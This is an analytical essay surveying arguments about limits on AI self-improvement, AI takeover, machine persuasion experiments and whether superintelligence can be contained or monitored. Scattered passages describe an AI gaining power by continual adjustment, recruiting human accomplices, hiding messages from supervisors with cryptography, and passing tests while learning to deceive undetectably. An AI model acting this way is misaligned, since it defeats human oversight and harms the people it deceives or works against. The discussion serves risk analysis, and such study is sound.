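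The limit depends heavily on how fast the difficulty grows. If difficulty is the *k*th power of intelligence, the limit in this version of the model is 2^(*k*/(*k* − 1)).

| Power *k* | Highest level the AI systems approach |
|---|---|
| 1 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.8 |

Nobody knows how to measure intelligence in these units or what the right value of *k* is, and complexity theory doesn't supply that value. Naam thinks the difficulty may well grow exponentially, as it seems to for exact solutions to the travelling-salesman problem. But an AI designer only needs to find a mind better than the last one, not the best possible mind of a given size. We can infer little from worst-case hardness about how difficult that is.

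Even a limit of 4 is no comfort, because it means four times the ability of the whole team that built the first system. Gwern notes that the writers who made the idea famous, the statistician I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge, never required improvement to continue for ever. What matters is that it stops somewhere above the human level. Brains already show diminishing returns, in Gwern's view. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse and is hardly eleven times as clever, yet humans, with 113 times as many as a cat, have remade the planet. (Elephants have three times as many as humans and have not, so the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation.)

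Gwern's strongest objection is that Naam holds computing power fixed. In the model with squares, the AI systems can keep doubling their intelligence if each generation has twice the computing power of the one before. The tenth doubling would need 512 times as much computing power as the first. A rich company might provide that, but it would have to wait for factories to make the chips.

With no extra hardware, each generation could instead take longer than the last. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year, and each later doubling needs four times as much work from a designer only twice as able. The second doubling would then take two years, the third four and the fourth eight. *The AI explosion might never happen* calls this a "software fizzle" and contrasts it with a "software singularity", in which each doubling is quicker than the last. If each doubling needed only 1.5 times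 as much research as the one before, and research still doubled in speed each time, the second would take nine months and the third less than seven. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, but in practice the returns would worsen long before that.

Walsh raised a related doubt, that an AI system might improve itself for ever and still gain only a limited amount in total. If the first improvement adds 1 unit, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, the total never exceeds 2. Yampolskiy answers, correctly, that other shrinking gains add up without limit. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … eventually passes any number, but it can take very long to do so. It needs 12,367 improvements to pass 10 and about 270 million to pass 20. Growth this slow is hardly an intelligence explosion unless the improvements also come faster and faster.

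Yampolskiy also says that the physical limits may be too far away to matter, and that a system needn't solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He takes more seriously another of Walsh's objections, that being good at a task is different from being good at improving your own ability to do it. He replies that a system better than people in every field would also be better at AI research, but he admits that nobody knows whether much improvement is possible.

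Self-improvement could be dangerous even if it soon stopped. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that it would probably speed up AI development more than safety research or society's efforts to adapt. Each new model might also differ more from the last, so people would have less warning of new abilities. A single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

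### Planning in an unpredictable world

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make the best case for reassurance in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that future AI systems will be far better than people in many fields, but doubt that this will include long-term strategy, because the further ahead anyone looks, the more chance matters, until the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule. An AI chief executive might therefore have little or no advantage over a human one, even though an AI engineer would have a big one.

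Barak and Edelman also think that a hostile AI with long-term aims would face humans who have AI systems of their own, rather than the unaided humans people usually imagine. These systems would be designed for short tasks such as writing secure software or checking a plan. Their test case is a pair of rival companies, one run entirely by AI and the other run by a person with AI engineers and advisers. If they are right, the company run by a person would be roughly as successful as the one run by AI.

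One reason is how developers train AI systems. In a game, a program can try a move millions of times and see who wins, but a ten-year business strategy gives one result after ten years. Even in a simulation, if each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, fewer than 1 in 100 attempts at a 500-step plan reach the end, so the system rarely learns what would have worked.

Barak and Edelman also cite the intelligence tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Chief executives of large companies scored higher than about 80 per cent of men, and doctors higher than about 88 per cent, yet the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman infer that long-term leadership depends less than medicine does on the ability these tests measure. In a detailed reply on the same page, one reader calls this the weakest part of the essay. Executives also need experience, companies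 don't always choose the best candidate, and high pay may mean that small differences in ability matter a lot. The scores also cover a narrow range of human ability, so they can't show what a mind far outside that range would achieve.

A plan to gain power may not need much foresight. Gwern quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's summary of a lecture on weather by John von Neumann, who expected people to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A pinball player who can keep correcting the ball's path needs to see only one bounce ahead. Similarly, a system that noticed changes quickly and responded well could keep improving its position without a ten-year plan. Barak and Edelman's argument is strong against a fixed, elaborate scheme but weaker against an opponent that keeps adjusting.

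The reader who criticised the Swedish evidence sees a bigger problem with relying on AI systems for protection. If they do most of the guarding against other AI systems, people are safe only if those systems are on their side. The reader still agrees with much of the essay and thinks that deliberately preferring narrow, short-term systems could delay the danger significantly, though not for ever.

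### Can a machine manipulate people who are hard to predict?

Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and they think it likely that this makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. Without such predictions, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. They say only "might" because nobody knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies small uncertainties, as a chaotic system would. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about manipulation, pointing out that being much cleverer than a dog or a small child is little help in getting it to give up a bone or a toy.

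Experiments now provide better evidence on ordinary persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed against ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts could choose their issues, do research beforehand, practise for hours and win bonuses of £1,000.

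The researchers then gave the experts a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own performance and see what the AI would have said at important moments. The coached experts still lost, but they could match the AI when it had to write at human speed and keep its messages to human length. Its advantage seems to have come mostly from supplying more information faster, rather than from any deep insight into the other person's mind.

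In the last experiment, the AI and canvassers from a British fundraising firm tried to persuade people to give real money to Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective. This is good evidence that AI-written text can change what people do as well as what they say. It is weaker evidence about canvassing in general, because canvassers usually work face to face, where people may find it harder to refuse.

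These results don't contradict Heninger and Johnson, whose claim is about controlling a particular person precisely over a long period. A fundraiser only needs more people to give, and doesn't have to know in advance which ones. A hostile AI that needed a single accomplice could likewise approach thousands of people and work with whoever agreed, though any one of them could expose the plan by reporting it. People are also much more willing to give to a children's charity than to betray an employer or a country, and the experiments don't show how well AI can persuade people to act against strong interests or loyalties.

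### Limits on the defenders

Strong cryptography can help keep a superintelligence from reading people's messages, but AI systems could also use it to hide their own messages from the people supervising them.

Other limits mainly constrain the people trying to keep control. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that no program can always tell whether another program will harm people. Their proof builds on Turing's result that no program can always tell whether another will stop. For any program T, we could write a second program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anybody, and then does something harmful. The second program causes harm only if T eventually stops, so a perfect harm-checker could tell us whether any program stops. Turing showed that this is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

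Similar reasoning applies to almost any question about what programs do, so no general test for superintelligence can exist either. For the same reason, a superintelligence could have no general test of whether the successors it designed would share its aims.

The theorem is correct, but it rules out less than the title suggests, because it covers only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A checker could instead answer "safe", "harmful" or "don't know", and its owners could run only the programs it labelled safe, though this would block some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues count a system as containable only if its controllers stop it when it would do harm and let it run otherwise, so this cautious policy doesn't meet their definition, but the public might accept it.

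Their own example, the busy beaver, shows how much people can learn about particular programs. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes as many symbols as possible on a tape before it stops, and no general method can identify all of them. Among programs with five internal states, the record holder stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and in 2016 there were about 40 others that nobody had proved would run for ever. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and professionals settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof, which showed that the old record was the maximum.

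Engineers can also write programs to be easier to check, as they do for some railway software. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these techniques work only for very restricted programs, and that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be so restricted. They may be right, but that is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem applies equally to phone apps, which they acknowledge people use every day without any proof of safety.

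A program's owners can limit what it is able to do instead of predicting what it will do. A program with no connection to a bank can't move money, whatever code it runs. But a completely isolated superintelligence would be useless, and if people read its answers, it can influence them.

In practice, missing data may limit supervisors more than undecidability does. Suppose one AI system behaves well because its aims are good, and another only because it expects its developers to catch any misbehaviour. If both are equally likely to pass every test, the results can't show which kind of system the developers have. The reader who replied to Barak and Edelman argues that training could make this worse. If developers penalise every deception they discover, the system may learn not to deceive them, or to deceive them only in ways they won't discover. More tests of the same kind can't separate the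 two, so developers would need different evidence, perhaps from studying how the system works inside, which is one of the lines of research that Barak and Edelman recommend.
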